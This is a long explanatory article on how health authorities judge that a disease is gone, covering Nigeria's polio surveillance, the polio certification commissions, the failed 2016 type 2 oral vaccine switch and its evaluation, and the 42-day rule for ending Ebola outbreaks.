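*Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) builds such a tree for wild polio in Nigeria. For health workers to detect an infection through its symptoms, the child must become paralysed, which happens in about 1 infection in 200. Someone must then notify the health system (90 per cent where reporting meets the target), staff must collect adequate stool samples (about 99 per cent in 2016), and the laboratory must find the virus (97 per cent). Multiplying these probabilities gives each infection about a 1 in 230 chance of being detected. The chance of detecting at least one infection is therefore about 4 per cent if there are ten infections, and detection is almost certain if there are a thousand.

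Some of these probabilities rest on better evidence than others. The researchers could count stool samples but not paralysed children who went unreported, so they assumed the 90 per cent, with a range of 60 to 99. This assumption was the largest source of uncertainty in this branch of the tree.

Anyone calculating S must also specify how much infection the search should be able to find. Vets call this the design prevalence, the level that the hazard would reach if it were present at all. *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling*, a Swiss study of two cattle diseases, took a value of 0.2 per cent of herds from the international animal health code. By the rule of three, ruling out that level with a perfect test takes about 1,500 randomly chosen herds. The Swiss researchers used their scenario tree to pick farms at higher risk, such as those that imported cattle, so that they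 could sample fewer herds.

Raising the design prevalence, the level of infection that surveillance must be able to detect, makes it easier to conclude that a disease is absent. Nightingale and colleagues required surveillance to be able to detect one infection per 100,000 children in any one of Nigeria's 774 districts. When they relaxed this to one in 10,000, the model reached 95 per cent confidence that the virus was absent after about 12 months without a detected case. At one in 1,000, it took only four months. The virus was still circulating at both points. The choice of design prevalence also had an important effect on the result in *Combining information from surveys of several species*, a study of a fox tapeworm in the Nordic countries.

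This choice is part of the criterion, so it is best made before the evidence arrives. The European Union reworded one criterion for a related reason. Scrapie, a brain disease of sheep and goats, has a long incubation period and no test that works on live animals. *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia* explains that absolute proof of freedom from scrapie is impossible, and that in 2013 the EU replaced the status of "scrapie-free" country with "negligible risk".

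### Why polio needs a longer silence than smallpox

Unlike smallpox, polio usually causes no symptoms, and people without symptoms still spread the virus. On average, type 1 of the wild virus paralyses one in 200 people it infects, type 3 one in 1,000 and type 2 one in 2,000. By the rule of three, a chain of 600 type 1 infections or 6,000 type 2 infections has about a 5 per cent chance of paralysing nobody. Those ratios apply to people with no immunity, so chains without paralysis can be longer in a partly vaccinated population.

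Eichner and Dietz (1996), in *ERADICATION OF POLIOMYELITIS*, used computer simulations to work out how long a population must go without a detected case before polio can be presumed gone. They simulated polio in a population of 200,000, with chance deciding who infected whom and who became paralysed. They then counted how often the virus was still circulating after case-free periods of a given length. After two years without a case, the probability of silent infection could still be as high as 38 per cent. It took more than three years to be 95 per cent certain that the virus had gone, and even after five years the probability of silent infection could be between 0.1 and 1 per cent.

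These results supported the polio programme's requirement of at least three years without a case of wild polio under good surveillance. The Americas had already waited three years before their certification in 1994. But Eichner and Dietz assumed that health workers would find every paralysed child and that the population mixed freely, and neither was true of the places where polio lasted longest.

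Duintjer Tebbens, Kalkowska and Thompson (2019) report in *Global certification of wild poliovirus eradication* that a type 3 poliovirus reappeared in Sudan and Chad in 2004 after no reported cases from 1997 to 2003, twice the required wait. They also review later simulations of particular places. In these, 95 per cent confidence that the virus was gone required between six months and three years without a detection if health workers found every case, and longer if they missed some. The range depends partly on the population's starting immunity, because the virus dies out slowly where vaccination is only just sufficient to stop it.

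### Testing the surveillance itself

Polio programmes check their surveillance by counting children who develop acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden limp weakness, for reasons unrelated to polio. A working system should report these children whether or not polio is present. In countries where polio is endemic, the target is at least two such cases a year per 100,000 children under 15, with adequate stool samples from at least 85 per cent of them. A district that reports no cases is probably not looking for them. Chickenpox cases served the same purpose in India's smallpox searches, as do flaws planted to test an AI auditor.

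The paralysis rate is a good test of whether a system is running at all, but it is harder to convert into a sensitivity. Most Nigerian districts reported at least ten times the target between 2013 and 2016, and Nightingale and colleagues found no clear way to tell whether a district at ten times the target was any better at finding polio than one at five times. The rate is also an average over everyone in a district, so diligent reporting in the towns can raise it even if nobody visits the villages.

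Sewage sampling can detect polio even when nobody is paralysed, because infected people shed the virus in their stools. In 2013 it alerted Israel to wild polio when there were no cases. In New York's 2022 outbreak, one person became paralysed in June, and wastewater samples still contained the virus the following February, according to *Modeling undetected poliovirus circulation following the 2022 outbreak in the United States* (Kalkowska, Badizadegan and colleagues, 2024). Sampling has become more important as countries adopt the injected vaccine. This vaccine protects people from paralysis but does not reliably stop them from spreading the virus, so the gaps between visible cases grow longer, according to *Characterization of environmental and clinical surveillance inputs*.

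Sewage sampling has a built-in check on whether it is working. Laboratories should find some enterovirus, the group that includes poliovirus, in at least half of the samples. But a sampling site covers only the people upstream of it, and places without sewers are often where polio spreads most easily. Nightingale and colleagues counted everyone within five kilometres of a site as covered, which they considered generous. In months when sites covered more than a tenth of a Nigerian district's population, the chance of detection averaged 96 per cent. Across all districts and months it averaged 2.6 per cent, because most districts had little or no sampling.

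Genetic sequencing can reveal transmission that surveillance missed. Poliovirus mutates at a fairly steady rate, so a virus that differs a lot from every known relative must have spread undetected for some time. Laboratories treat a difference of 1.5 per cent or more in one gene region as a sign of a gap in surveillance. *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication*, a report on Nigeria from November 2014, records 10 such viruses among 103 in 2012, 10 among 53 in 2013 and 2 among 6 in the first nine months of 2014. Six viruses are too few to establish a trend, but finding two such viruses among the last six was a reason for caution about the absence of detected cases that followed.

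### Borno, 2016

Nigeria's last known case of wild polio began on 24 July 2014. *Has Wild Poliovirus Been Eliminated from Nigeria?* (Famulare 2015) used data up to March 2015 and put the probability of elimination at 84 per cent. If the virus was still there, the model gave a 99 per cent chance of a new case by the end of 2015. Famulare also made much more pessimistic assumptions: surveillance found only half of all paralysed children, and the virus was spreading at the rate that allows the longest gap between detected cases. Under these assumptions, the probability of elimination would still be 93 per cent if no case appeared by the end of 2015.

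In September 2015 the WHO took Nigeria off its list of polio-endemic countries. Certifying the country as polio-free would have required three years without a detected case, but the programme began preparing to document that status. No new cases were detected by the end of the year.

On 10 August 2016 the authorities reported two paralysed children in Borno, a north-eastern state that had faced an insurgency for years. Two more cases followed in September, in children whose families had left areas that health workers could not enter. Nnadi, Damisa and colleagues (2017), in *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas*, report that the closest known relative of these viruses dated from 2013. *Survey of poliovirus antibodies in Borno and Yobe States, North-Eastern Nigeria* traces the link to 2012. Either way, the virus had been spreading undetected since well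 before the country's period without detected cases began.

Health workers had been unable to reach about half of Borno's settlements for two years. Areas held by insurgents had no polio vaccination or surveillance. Health workers found all four cases in places they could enter, so they learned of the hidden transmission only because people had moved.

Famulare's pessimistic version allowed for missed cases but assumed that surveillance was equally likely to find a case anywhere. Suppose ten children become paralysed in a country where surveillance has an average sensitivity of 50 per cent. If health workers have an even chance of finding each child, they will miss all ten about once in a thousand times. If they instead find every case in one half of the country and none in the other, and all ten children live in the second half, they will miss all ten every time.

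Many people in the programme knew about the closed areas but, according to *Historical reconstruction of inaccessibility status in Local Government Areas*, believed the populations there were too small and scattered to keep the virus circulating after 2014. This hypothesis was reasonable, and it allowed them to treat the absence of detected cases elsewhere as evidence about the whole country. But surveillance could not provide evidence for the hypothesis, because it did not reach the closed areas.

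### How later models changed the estimates

Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues simulated the spread of poliovirus in isolated populations of different sizes. Groups of 4,000 people or fewer could not sustain the virus for more than five years, because it ran out of people to infect. Large groups had so many paralysed children that even poor surveillance would probably detect one. Undetected spread was hardest to rule out in groups of roughly 20,000 to 30,000 people. If health workers found only one case in ten in such a group, it could take up to nine years without a detected case to be 95 per cent confident that the virus was gone. If they found every case, two and a half years would be enough.

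These figures apply to groups that have no contact with outsiders, which are rare. When a poorly vaccinated group mixed even moderately with its neighbours, cases spread to the neighbours and their surveillance detected them. A certifying body is therefore most likely to miss cases in isolated groups of a few tens of thousands, which are easy to overlook in a national average.

Kalkowska and Thompson (2021), in *Modeling undetected live poliovirus circulation after apparent interruption of transmission*, simulated polio transmission in Borno and the neighbouring state of Yobe, including two groups cut off by the fighting. Under the conditions of 2014 to 2016, confidence that transmission had stopped did not reach 95 per cent until about 29 months after the last case. The two states had gone 26 months without a detected case when the first child in Borno fell ill, so a certifying body that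 insisted on 95 per cent would still have been waiting. In nearly one simulation in five, the virus persisted at a low level and caused an outbreak in 2016. The outbreak was therefore an ordinary risk, though the modellers already knew how isolated the groups had been.

Nightingale and colleagues applied their scenario tree to the same period. They estimated that surveillance had a 5 to 9 per cent chance each month of finding the virus if it was present anywhere in Nigeria at the design prevalence. They started from a 50 per cent probability that the virus was absent, and 23 months without a detected case raised this to 85 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 77 to 90 per cent. The basic formula gives nearly the same answer, 84 per cent, if the chance of detection is a constant 7 per cent a month.

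Paralysis surveillance alone would have given a probability of 75 per cent, and sewage sampling alone 65 per cent. Those are odds of 3 to 1 and about 1.9 to 1, and multiplying them gives 5.6 to 1, or 85 per cent. The multiplication is valid only if the two methods fail independently. In Borno the fighting kept away both the staff who looked for paralysed children and those who collected sewage, so part of what the second method seemed to add was probably double counted. The researchers acknowledge this and found a weak correlation between the two methods across districts. They expect that correcting for it would lengthen the wait only slightly.

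The even prior is also questionable, because health workers had detected the virus just a month before the count began. With a starting probability of 90 per cent that the virus was still present, the same 23 months would have given a roughly 40 per cent probability that it was absent. The researchers acknowledge that an even prior could be optimistic and suggest asking experts on the country to set it.

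Under the model, confidence that wild polio was absent passed 95 per cent about two years and nine months after the 2016 cases, with no more detected. It was 98 per cent in August 2020, when the regional commission certified the African region free of wild polio. Waiting longer would have added little on these assumptions, because the model included a chance of about 1 in 1,000 each month that someone would bring the virus back, and that risk alone limits confidence to about 99 per cent.

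Nightingale and colleagues think the two results validate their method, because it gave a moderate probability when the virus was still there and a high one when it had apparently gone. This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because it comes from one country and two periods, and the researchers knew both outcomes when they judged their design prevalence and prior reasonable. A prediction for Pakistan or Afghanistan, made before anyone knows the answer, would be a harder test.

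These calculations don't determine how much confidence is enough. Kalkowska and Thompson leave that threshold to the health leaders who make certification decisions. Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues set it by weighing the drawbacks of waiting against the risk of stopping too early. Each extra year of waiting means another year of paying for the oral vaccine, which itself paralyses a small number of people, while stopping too early could let wild polio return. If governments were confident that they could contain an outbreak without restarting the vaccine, they could reasonably certify at a lower probability that the virus is absent, but they would have to accept a greater risk of finding it after the commission had signed.

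## Polio certification and the 2016 vaccine switch that relied on it

The Global Commission for the Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication would issue the certificate that ends the campaign against polio. It judges the results of the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership formed in 1988 whose core members include the WHO, UNICEF, Rotary International and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The commission has already certified that two of the three types of wild poliovirus are gone. After it certified the eradication of type 2, governments withdrew the type 2 component of the oral vaccine. The certificate was correct, but over the next eight years type 2 viruses descended from the vaccine paralysed more than 3,300 children.

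### National, regional and global commissions

A national committee in each country gathers the evidence. Each of the WHO's six regions has a commission that reviews the national reports and decides whether wild poliovirus has disappeared from the region. The six regional chairs make up the global commission, according to GPEI's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission* (2026). The chairs know the evidence well, but their global review partly covers conclusions they have already signed. Many members of the smallpox commission were in the same position.

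The regional commissions keep working after they certify, because the virus can return. The Western Pacific commission, which certified its region in 2000, was still reaffirming the finding in 2025. After Africa's certification in 2020, wild virus from Pakistan caused an outbreak in southern Africa that officials declared over only in 2024. In 2025, wild type 1 was found in German sewage. In November 2025 the global commission proposed new guidance under which certified regions would have to show both that they are free of wild type 1 and that they would have detected it if it had been circulating.

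The basic criterion has been at least three years without wild polio under good surveillance, but the commission's task has grown. GPEI's *GCC reviews global certification criteria* reports that the commission's members met in Geneva in June 2022 to reconsider the global criteria. That year the programme also added eliminating vaccine-derived type 2 outbreaks to its strategy, according to GPEI's *Sustaining a Polio-free World* (2026). The commission therefore expects to certify the absence of these viruses too, which it had not been asked to do in 2015.

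The commission also oversees the laboratories and vaccine factories that keep poliovirus. The smallpox criterion did not cover such facilities as a source of infection. There were 71 of them in 21 countries in October 2025, down from 102 in 30 countries in 2018. All are supposed to have a full containment certificate by the end of 2026, but only three had one by November 2025. The United States, with 22 facilities, had not given the commission any information about their containment. The commission could only express "deep concern", since it cannot inspect a facility without the host country's cooperation.

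### A separate certificate for each type

The commission certified the eradication of wild type 2 at a meeting in Bali in September 2015. The indigenous virus was last detected in 1999, 16 years earlier, which was more than five times the required wait. That margin was valuable because type 2 so rarely causes paralysis. The commission certified the eradication of type 3 in October 2019, according to Africanews' *Two down one to go WHO celebrates eradication of wild polio virus* (2019).

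Type 1 is still spreading in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The two countries had 41 cases in 24 districts in 2025, down from 99 cases in 49 districts in 2024, according to the WHO's director-general in EMPHNET's *Vaccines are bringing us closer to the eradication of polio* (2026). The fall is progress, but case counts understate how far the virus has spread. Karachi had reported no cases in 2025 by late October, yet its sewage kept testing positive, and most of the viruses were genetically linked, which points to continued transmission within the city. Afghanistan also sends its samples to a laboratory in Islamabad, and a border closure delayed them from 12 October 2025. Until the laboratory could clear the backlog, a lack of newly reported Afghan cases was weak evidence that there were none.

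In November 2025 the commission called it "highly unlikely" that type 1 transmission would stop by the end of 2026. Even if it did, certification could not come before 2029. The programme's own targets were earlier. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* shows that in October 2025 the target was still to certify type 1 by 2027. Two meetings later, WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* gave a target of stopping the virus in 2026 and certifying afterwards. The commission, which does not run the campaign, was willing to state publicly that the programme would probably miss its date.

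The commission certified each type of poliovirus separately, so governments could make the vaccine change they planned for type 2 without waiting for type 1 to be certified.

### Why the type 2 vaccine had to go

The oral vaccine contains live, weakened polioviruses. They multiply in a child's gut and spread to other people, which can immunise children whom vaccinators missed. But the viruses mutate as they multiply, and sometimes they regain the ability to damage nerves within weeks, while still in the vaccinated child. The trivalent vaccine, which covered all three types of poliovirus, caused an estimated 200 to 400 cases of paralysis a year in this way.

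Where many children lack immunity, the vaccine virus can also keep passing from person to person until it spreads and paralyses as wild virus does. These vaccine-derived outbreaks caused 318 known cases of paralysis from type 2 virus in 15 countries between January 2010 and April 2016.

Type 2 accounted for more than 90 per cent of cases in vaccine-derived outbreaks and up to 38 per cent of cases caused directly by the vaccine, according to GPEI's *OPV Cessation*. Once wild type 2 had gone, the vaccine was the only source of type 2 polio. It seemed that type 2 polio would disappear if countries switched to a bivalent vaccine, which covers only types 1 and 3.

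The switch would remove protection against type 2 virus along with its source. Children born afterwards would have no gut immunity to type 2, so they could spread it even if the injectable vaccine, which contains killed virus, protected them from paralysis. Any type 2 virus still circulating therefore had to die out in the first two or three years, before too many of these children had been born. Health workers would have to fight any outbreak with a stockpiled monovalent oral vaccine, which contains only type 2. This vaccine could itself start a new outbreak wherever a campaign missed too many children.

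All countries using the oral vaccine had to switch at about the same time, because a country that kept using type 2 vaccine could export the virus to neighbours that had stopped. The WHO's Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization (SAGE) recommended a synchronised switch, which Farrell, Hampton and colleagues describe in *Monitoring and Validation of the Global Replacement of tOPV with bOPV* (2017). It took place over two weeks in April 2016, though a few countries finished in May.

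### Which conditions the programme had met

GPEI's strategic plan for 2013 to 2018 set conditions for the switch, and SAGE refined them in October 2014. In 2023 GPEI commissioned a formal evaluation, which compared each condition with what had happened. The table draws on the final version, *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024).

| Condition | Position at the switch | Met? |
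|---|---|---|
| Wild type 2 eradicated | Certified in September 2015 | Yes |
| Bivalent vaccine licensed and in sufficient supply | Licensed or approved everywhere, with no shortages | Yes |
| No persistent vaccine-derived type 2 outbreaks | One known outbreak still active and several undetected | No |
| At least one dose of injectable vaccine in every country using the oral vaccine | About half the required supply | No |
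| Stockpile of type 2 vaccine for outbreaks | 519 million doses against 750 million first planned | No |
| Capacity to respond to outbreaks | Too little vaccine to follow the agreed procedures | No |
| Surveillance able to find vaccine-derived type 2 early | Outbreaks missed in several countries | No |
| Containment of type 2 viruses | Large quantities of type 2 vaccine still in storage | No |

Some of these verdicts depend on hindsight. Where the original plan had no measurable standard, Molodecky and Sutter proposed one and asked a board of senior polio experts to approve it. Reviews just after the switch had concluded that the programme had largely met its conditions. But GPEI's leaders knew about several of the shortfalls at the time.

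The planners of the switch knew by 2015 that there would not be enough injectable vaccine. By the time of the switch, they had secured 233 million doses and were 208 million short. They went ahead with it, and gave priority for the vaccine to countries with a history of outbreaks or with wild type 1 poliovirus. Twenty countries that seemed to be at lower risk had to wait, including Angola and Ghana, which did not introduce the vaccine until January 2018. Vaccine-derived outbreaks later paralysed 141 children in Angola and 33 in Ghana.

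The stockpile was also smaller because planners had lowered its target size. They expected three outbreaks in the first year and fewer each year after. They predicted about the right number of outbreaks from vaccine given before the switch, but wrongly assumed that health workers would stop those outbreaks.

The plan had no benchmark for population immunity. Estimates from early 2015 showed gaps in immunity in many high-risk areas, and most countries responded with extra trivalent campaigns. National figures overstated how many children these campaigns reached, and few people checked the figures for smaller areas. The Democratic Republic of the Congo held no type 2 campaigns for almost a year, then held two in quick succession in March and April 2016. Molodecky and Sutter blame this rush for leaving immunity too low and for starting some of the outbreaks that followed.

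The condition on vaccine-derived outbreaks shows how much depended on surveillance. The switch would be delayed until at least April 2017 if any outbreak had persisted for six months or more between March and September 2015. The rule did not cover outbreaks detected between October 2015 and the switch. Health workers detected four outbreaks between March 2015 and April 2016 and stopped three of them before the switch. They found the fourth, in Borno, Nigeria, only in the last days of April. Based on the known cases, Molodecky and Sutter write that the programme had "largely met" this condition, but their summary table marks it as not met.

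At least three more outbreaks had already begun undetected in Somalia, Syria and the Philippines. Genetic evidence suggests that the Philippine outbreak began around March 2014, but health workers did not detect it until June 2019. Treating the outbreak condition as satisfied was a false clearance, meaning a finding that a hazard is absent or controlled when it is not.

Those three outbreaks spread less than the ones that began in Nigeria and the Congo shortly before the switch. The Nigerian and Congolese viruses were so new in April 2016 that they might not have counted as persistent even if someone had found them. Better surveillance might therefore have delayed the switch, but the rule as written could still have excluded the most damaging outbreaks.

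The commission had established that wild type 2 no longer existed, and without that finding it would have been reckless to withdraw the vaccine. But the safety of withdrawal also depended on whether vaccine-derived type 2 was circulating, how many children were immune, and how fast health workers could stop an outbreak. No independent commission certified these conditions. GPEI judged them with advice from SAGE, and Molodecky and Sutter conclude that this technical oversight missed important weaknesses in the plan.

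The order of events also made a delay less likely. In April 2015, five months before the commission certified wild poliovirus type 2 as eradicated, SAGE had named April 2016 as the date for the switch. By the time the shortfalls were clear, 155 countries and territories were preparing to change vaccines in the same two weeks, and manufacturers were moving to the bivalent vaccine.

### Eight years of outbreaks

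The first two years after the switch went fairly well, with known outbreaks only in the Congo, Nigeria, Pakistan and Syria. Pakistan and Syria stopped theirs quickly with many large campaigns, but Nigeria and the Congo did not. There were 84 cases in seven countries in the third year and 544 in 21 countries in the fourth. The fifth year was the worst, with more than 1,000 cases in 24 countries, followed by 758 cases in the sixth year and 601 in the seventh.

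By May 2024, vaccine-derived type 2 poliovirus had infected people or appeared in sewage in 53 countries, and had paralysed children in 43 of them. GPEI had spent more than $1.8 billion responding to the outbreaks.

Manufacturers had stopped making type 2 vaccine in bulk because strict containment rules were about to apply, so GPEI could not quickly buy more for its stockpile. The original guidelines called for at least five rounds of vaccination, each reaching at least two million people. By mid-2017 GPEI had halved both numbers and no longer recommended the injectable vaccine for outbreaks. A study supported using fewer rounds, but GPEI reduced the target population mainly to save vaccine. Health workers used about 110 million doses in both the third and fourth years, although the fourth had more than six times as many cases.

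These small campaigns often missed the virus. In the fourth year, 42 per cent of detections were in provinces left out of their country's campaigns. Another 26 per cent were in provinces where health workers had already vaccinated, which indicates that they had missed too many children. Campaigns were also often late. For 44 per cent of detections, the next campaign came more than three months after headquarters had heard of the virus.

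Meanwhile, the monovalent vaccine was starting new outbreaks. Of 26 separate vaccine-derived viruses that appeared in the Congo after the switch, 22 came from type 2 vaccine used inside the country. Health workers stopped about 70 per cent of the 26, but new ones kept appearing. Nigeria had 14, all from vaccine used there. One of these, first detected in July 2020, caused more than 760 cases in 15 countries.

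Many people in the programme hoped that a new vaccine would break this cycle. The novel oral vaccine for type 2, or nOPV2, uses a more genetically stable virus that is less likely to regain its ability to paralyse. It came into use in March 2021. Some governments had delayed campaigns with the old vaccine while they waited for it, which gave the virus time to spread. By May 2024, nOPV2 had given rise to at least 15 vaccine-derived viruses in ten countries, with 94 cases. Those numbers are small given that children in 42 countries have received more than 1.2 billion doses, but they mean that nOPV2 reduces the risk of new outbreaks without removing it.

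Egypt's experience shows that the injectable vaccine could prevent paralysis even while the virus was spreading. More than 95 per cent of children there received their routine vaccinations. Vaccine-derived type 2 poliovirus spread through the country between 2020 and 2022 and appeared repeatedly in sewage, but no child was paralysed. In the Congo, where routine coverage was as low as 38 per cent in places or years with poor services, more than 700 children were paralysed.

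### "An unqualified failure"

The famous description of the switch as "an unqualified failure" comes from the April 2024 draft of *Evaluation of the Switch from trivalent Oral Poliovirus Vaccine* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024). The draft also blamed the "inability or unwillingness" of the programme's leaders to recognise and correct the problem. The final version of September 2024 changed these phrases to "a failure" and "inability", but kept the same numbers of cases, countries and dollars.

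The draft and final versions differ in substance on one assessment, the role of trivalent vaccine left in storage. GPEI's *Annex A* (2024), which accompanied the draft, described this vaccine as "KEY to overall failure". In most countries, inspectors had checked fewer than 30 per cent of local health facilities for it. But nearly all the later outbreaks began where health workers had recently used type 2 vaccine on purpose, and the final version concludes that leftover vials probably played a limited part. The possible exception is the 2019 outbreak in Pakistan, which spread to Afghanistan and caused more than 500 cases.

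The evaluators had ties to the programme. Roland Sutter had been responsible for policy on the switch at the WHO, and had written an article for the programme entitled *Study shows "the switch" was a success*. Natalia Molodecky had produced estimates of type 2 immunity that informed the decision. The CDC, one of GPEI's core partners, paid for the evaluation, and Rose Leke of the global commission sat on the board that advised them. People with this history might be expected to defend the decision and blame its execution. They did put most of the blame on the response to outbreaks, but they also listed the lapses in readiness and concluded that a project they had worked on had failed, which makes their overall verdict more credible.

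They found that the main cause was the failure to stop outbreaks while immunity from the old vaccine was still high. The programme's leaders had no definition of failure and no date for a formal review, so nothing obliged them to change course when cases rose sixfold in a year. They also could not easily reverse the switch, because production of type 2 vaccine had stopped. Modellers had earlier recommended that countries return type 2 to routine vaccination if cases passed a set threshold, but the programme's current strategy does not include that option.

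The evaluation describes a tenfold increase in cases, from 318 in a little over six years before the switch to more than 3,300 in the eight years after it. The yearly rate rose about eightfold. These figures count only vaccine-derived outbreaks, so they leave out the cases caused directly by the type 2 vaccine that the switch prevented. If the type 2 component caused up to 38 per cent of the 200 to 400 direct vaccine cases each year, keeping it in the vaccine for eight more years might have paralysed roughly 600 to 1,200 children. Outbreaks at the old rate would have added about 400 cases. On these rough assumptions, type 2 paralysis after the switch was still about two to three times what it would otherwise have been, a very bad result for a measure meant to eliminate it.

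In *Looking back at prospective modeling of outbreak response strategies*, Thompson, Kalkowska and Badizadegan (2023) examined whether better campaigns could have made the switch succeed. Before 2016, their group had estimated a 94 per cent chance of success if countries followed its advice on outbreaks. For the 2023 paper, they restarted their model from actual conditions at the end of 2016, including gaps in immunity, and ran each scenario 100 times up to the end of 2026.

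With campaigns like those that took place, type 2 transmission died out by the end of 34 per cent of runs. With the recommended campaigns, which had more rounds, covered wider areas and reached 80 per cent of children, it died out in 89 per cent. These campaigns would also have used about half as much vaccine, because outbreaks would have ended sooner. Without better campaigns, a version of nOPV2 that never regained the ability to paralyse would have raised the figure from 34 to only 64 per cent. A version that sometimes regained it would have made almost no difference.

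These results support the view that weak campaigns mattered more than the choice of vaccine. But the recommended campaigns were assumed to reach 80 per cent coverage everywhere, while real coverage in the model's worst areas was 15 per cent. Insecurity and weak health services contributed to the low coverage, and better instructions from Geneva would not have removed them. Thompson and colleagues also did not model a world without the switch, so they could not estimate how many cases it caused.

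The modelers make clear that GPEI proceeded without meeting all of its readiness criteria. They had never recommended making the injectable vaccine a condition, because it does little to stop transmission. Yet in their model, using it in every country cut expected cases from about 63,000 to 14,000 under the type of campaign actually used. Both numbers are far above the real total, partly because in some runs the virus reached India or Bangladesh, where it has so far not caused large outbreaks. The difference between them is still good evidence that the injectable vaccine protected many children from a failure elsewhere in the plan.

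When the draft appeared, Thompson told the journalist Leslie Roberts that it was "about time" someone declared the switch a failure, and cited "obvious management and leadership errors" (Roberts, in *'Unqualified failure' in polio vaccine policy left thousands of kids paralyzed*). In a statement on its website, GPEI accepted that the measures meant to reduce the risk, before and after the switch, had shortcomings. But it defended the decision itself, saying it was based on the best evidence available at the time, guided by SAGE and endorsed by the World Health Assembly. It also said that immunity in some places had proved lower than estimated.

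This defence is fair for the undetected outbreaks, which nobody could have taken into account in 2016, but much weaker for the injectable vaccine. GPEI had made that vaccine a condition of the switch and knew it had only half the doses it needed.

### Conditions for the next withdrawal

The programme still has to withdraw the bivalent vaccine eventually, for the same reason it withdrew type 2. A mistake would do more harm this time, because type 1 causes paralysis ten times as often as type 2. *Increasing Population Immunity Prior to Globally-Coordinated Cessation of Bivalent Oral Poliovirus Vaccine* models a withdrawal in 2027 without extra vaccination campaigns beforehand, and finds that it would lead to a rapid and substantial rise in type 1 paralysis.

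Molodecky and Sutter recommend that the programme define success and failure in advance, review progress every three months, and make a final judgement after two years. They recommend that manufacturers keep producing the withdrawn vaccine for at least five years, so that the decision could be reversed. They would also consider starting with the regions at lowest risk instead of the whole world at once, and they suggest having a group of critics prepare an alternative plan.

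SAGE has since endorsed three triggers for withdrawal. The commission must have certified that wild type 1 is eradicated and that vaccine-derived type 2 outbreaks are eliminated, and there must have been no vaccine-derived outbreak of type 1 or 3 lasting more than six months in the 24 months before the decision. The commission's certification would therefore bear much more directly on whether withdrawal is safe than it did in 2015, when the commission had to consider only wild virus. In November 2025 its members wrote that vaccine-derived viruses had in effect "replaced" wild virus in Africa.

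Those outbreaks are shrinking. GPEI reported 448 cases of vaccine-derived type 2 polio in 2024 and 161 in 2025 by mid-November. But nearly a quarter of the vaccine-derived viruses detected in 2025 had no close known relative, a sign of gaps in surveillance, and most of these came from Nigeria and Chad. Certifying that vaccine-derived viruses are gone will require better surveillance in those two countries than the programme has now.

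The plan has further conditions, which GPEI calls "enablers", and a team within the programme monitors progress on them. If the plan stays on schedule, large campaigns would begin in 46 countries in 2028 and the bivalent vaccine would be withdrawn in 2031. That schedule depends on meeting the target of stopping wild type 1 in 2026, which the commission considers highly unlikely.

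## Rules for declaring outbreaks and health emergencies over

The WHO's rule is to declare an Ebola outbreak in a single country over after 42 days without a new case. It has no numerical test for ending an international emergency and relies on judgement instead.

### The 42-day count

Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of someone who is ill with it or has died of it. Symptoms appear 2 to 21 days after infection, so the 42 days are twice the longest incubation period. Anyone infected by the last known patient should fall ill within the first 21 days. The second 21 days allow for one patient whom health workers missed. If that patient infected someone else when they fell ill, the new patient should have symptoms by about day 42, but two missed cases in a row could continue the outbreak past that point.

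The starting point for the count has changed over time. When Nigeria's outbreak ended in October 2014, the WHO (2014) counted from the last day anyone in the country had contact with a confirmed or probable patient. In Guinea a year later, according to WHO's *End of Ebola transmission in Guinea* (2015), the count began when the last patient tested negative for the second time. If the last patient dies, it begins with a safe burial. A laboratory can document a negative test, but investigators have to reconstruct the last contact from interviews.

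The declaration is also provisional. Guinea immediately began 90 days of heightened surveillance so that health workers would find any new case before it spread.

*A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak* (Djaafara, Imai and colleagues, 2020) collects rules used for other diseases. Officials declared a yellow fever outbreak over after six months without a new case, and a cholera outbreak over after seven weeks without one. For meningitis in Nigeria, they required eight weeks below the alert threshold rather than zero cases.

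### Liberia's four declarations

The WHO first declared Liberia free of Ebola on 9 May 2015. The country's laboratories had tested about 300 samples a week in April, and the WHO reported that all were negative. New cases appeared at the end of June. The WHO declared that outbreak over in September, but more cases followed in November. It made a third declaration on 14 January 2016 and a fourth on 9 June, after another cluster in April.

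The January announcement also stated that all known chains of transmission in West Africa had stopped. A day later, Sierra Leone confirmed that a young woman who had died that week had Ebola. This embarrassed the WHO, but its *Latest Ebola outbreak over in Liberia* (2016) had warned in its full title that new flare-ups were likely, and ten had already occurred.

Many of these flare-ups came from survivors who still carried the virus. It can persist in parts of the body after a patient recovers, and laboratories have detected it in semen up to 18 months after the first symptoms. The 42-day count can show that people have stopped infecting one another in the usual way, but it is weak evidence that no survivor still carries the virus.

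The most extreme case was in Guinea, where an Ebola outbreak in early 2021 was genetically linked to the epidemic that had ended in 2016, according to Healio's *Last Ebola patients discharged in DRC, Guinea* (2021). The virus had mutated far less than it would have in five years of spreading from person to person, so researchers concluded that it had persisted in a survivor. The WHO recorded 16 confirmed and 7 probable cases, with 12 deaths. No practical waiting period would have prevented this outbreak, because governments could not keep emergency measures in place for five years.

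The 90 days of heightened surveillance were better suited to the problem. Djaafara and colleagues note that some flare-ups came 51, 68, 78 and 80 days after a declaration, all within that period. The declarations were premature if they meant that no more cases would occur, but health workers were still looking for cases and contained the ones that appeared.

### How likely further cases are

Epidemiologists have tried to replace the fixed waiting period with an estimated probability that the outbreak is over. In *Rigorous surveillance is necessary for high confidence in end-of-outbreak declarations*, Thompson, Morgan and Jalava (2019) ran 10,000 simulations of Ebola in which health workers detected only some of the cases, and checked how often an undetected infection remained after a given wait.

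| Share of cases detected | Wait without a known case | Confidence that the outbreak is over |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42 days | over 97% |
| 79% | 42 days | 95% |
| 40% | 42 days | 84% |
| 40% | 62 days | 95% |
| 40% | 88 days | 99% |

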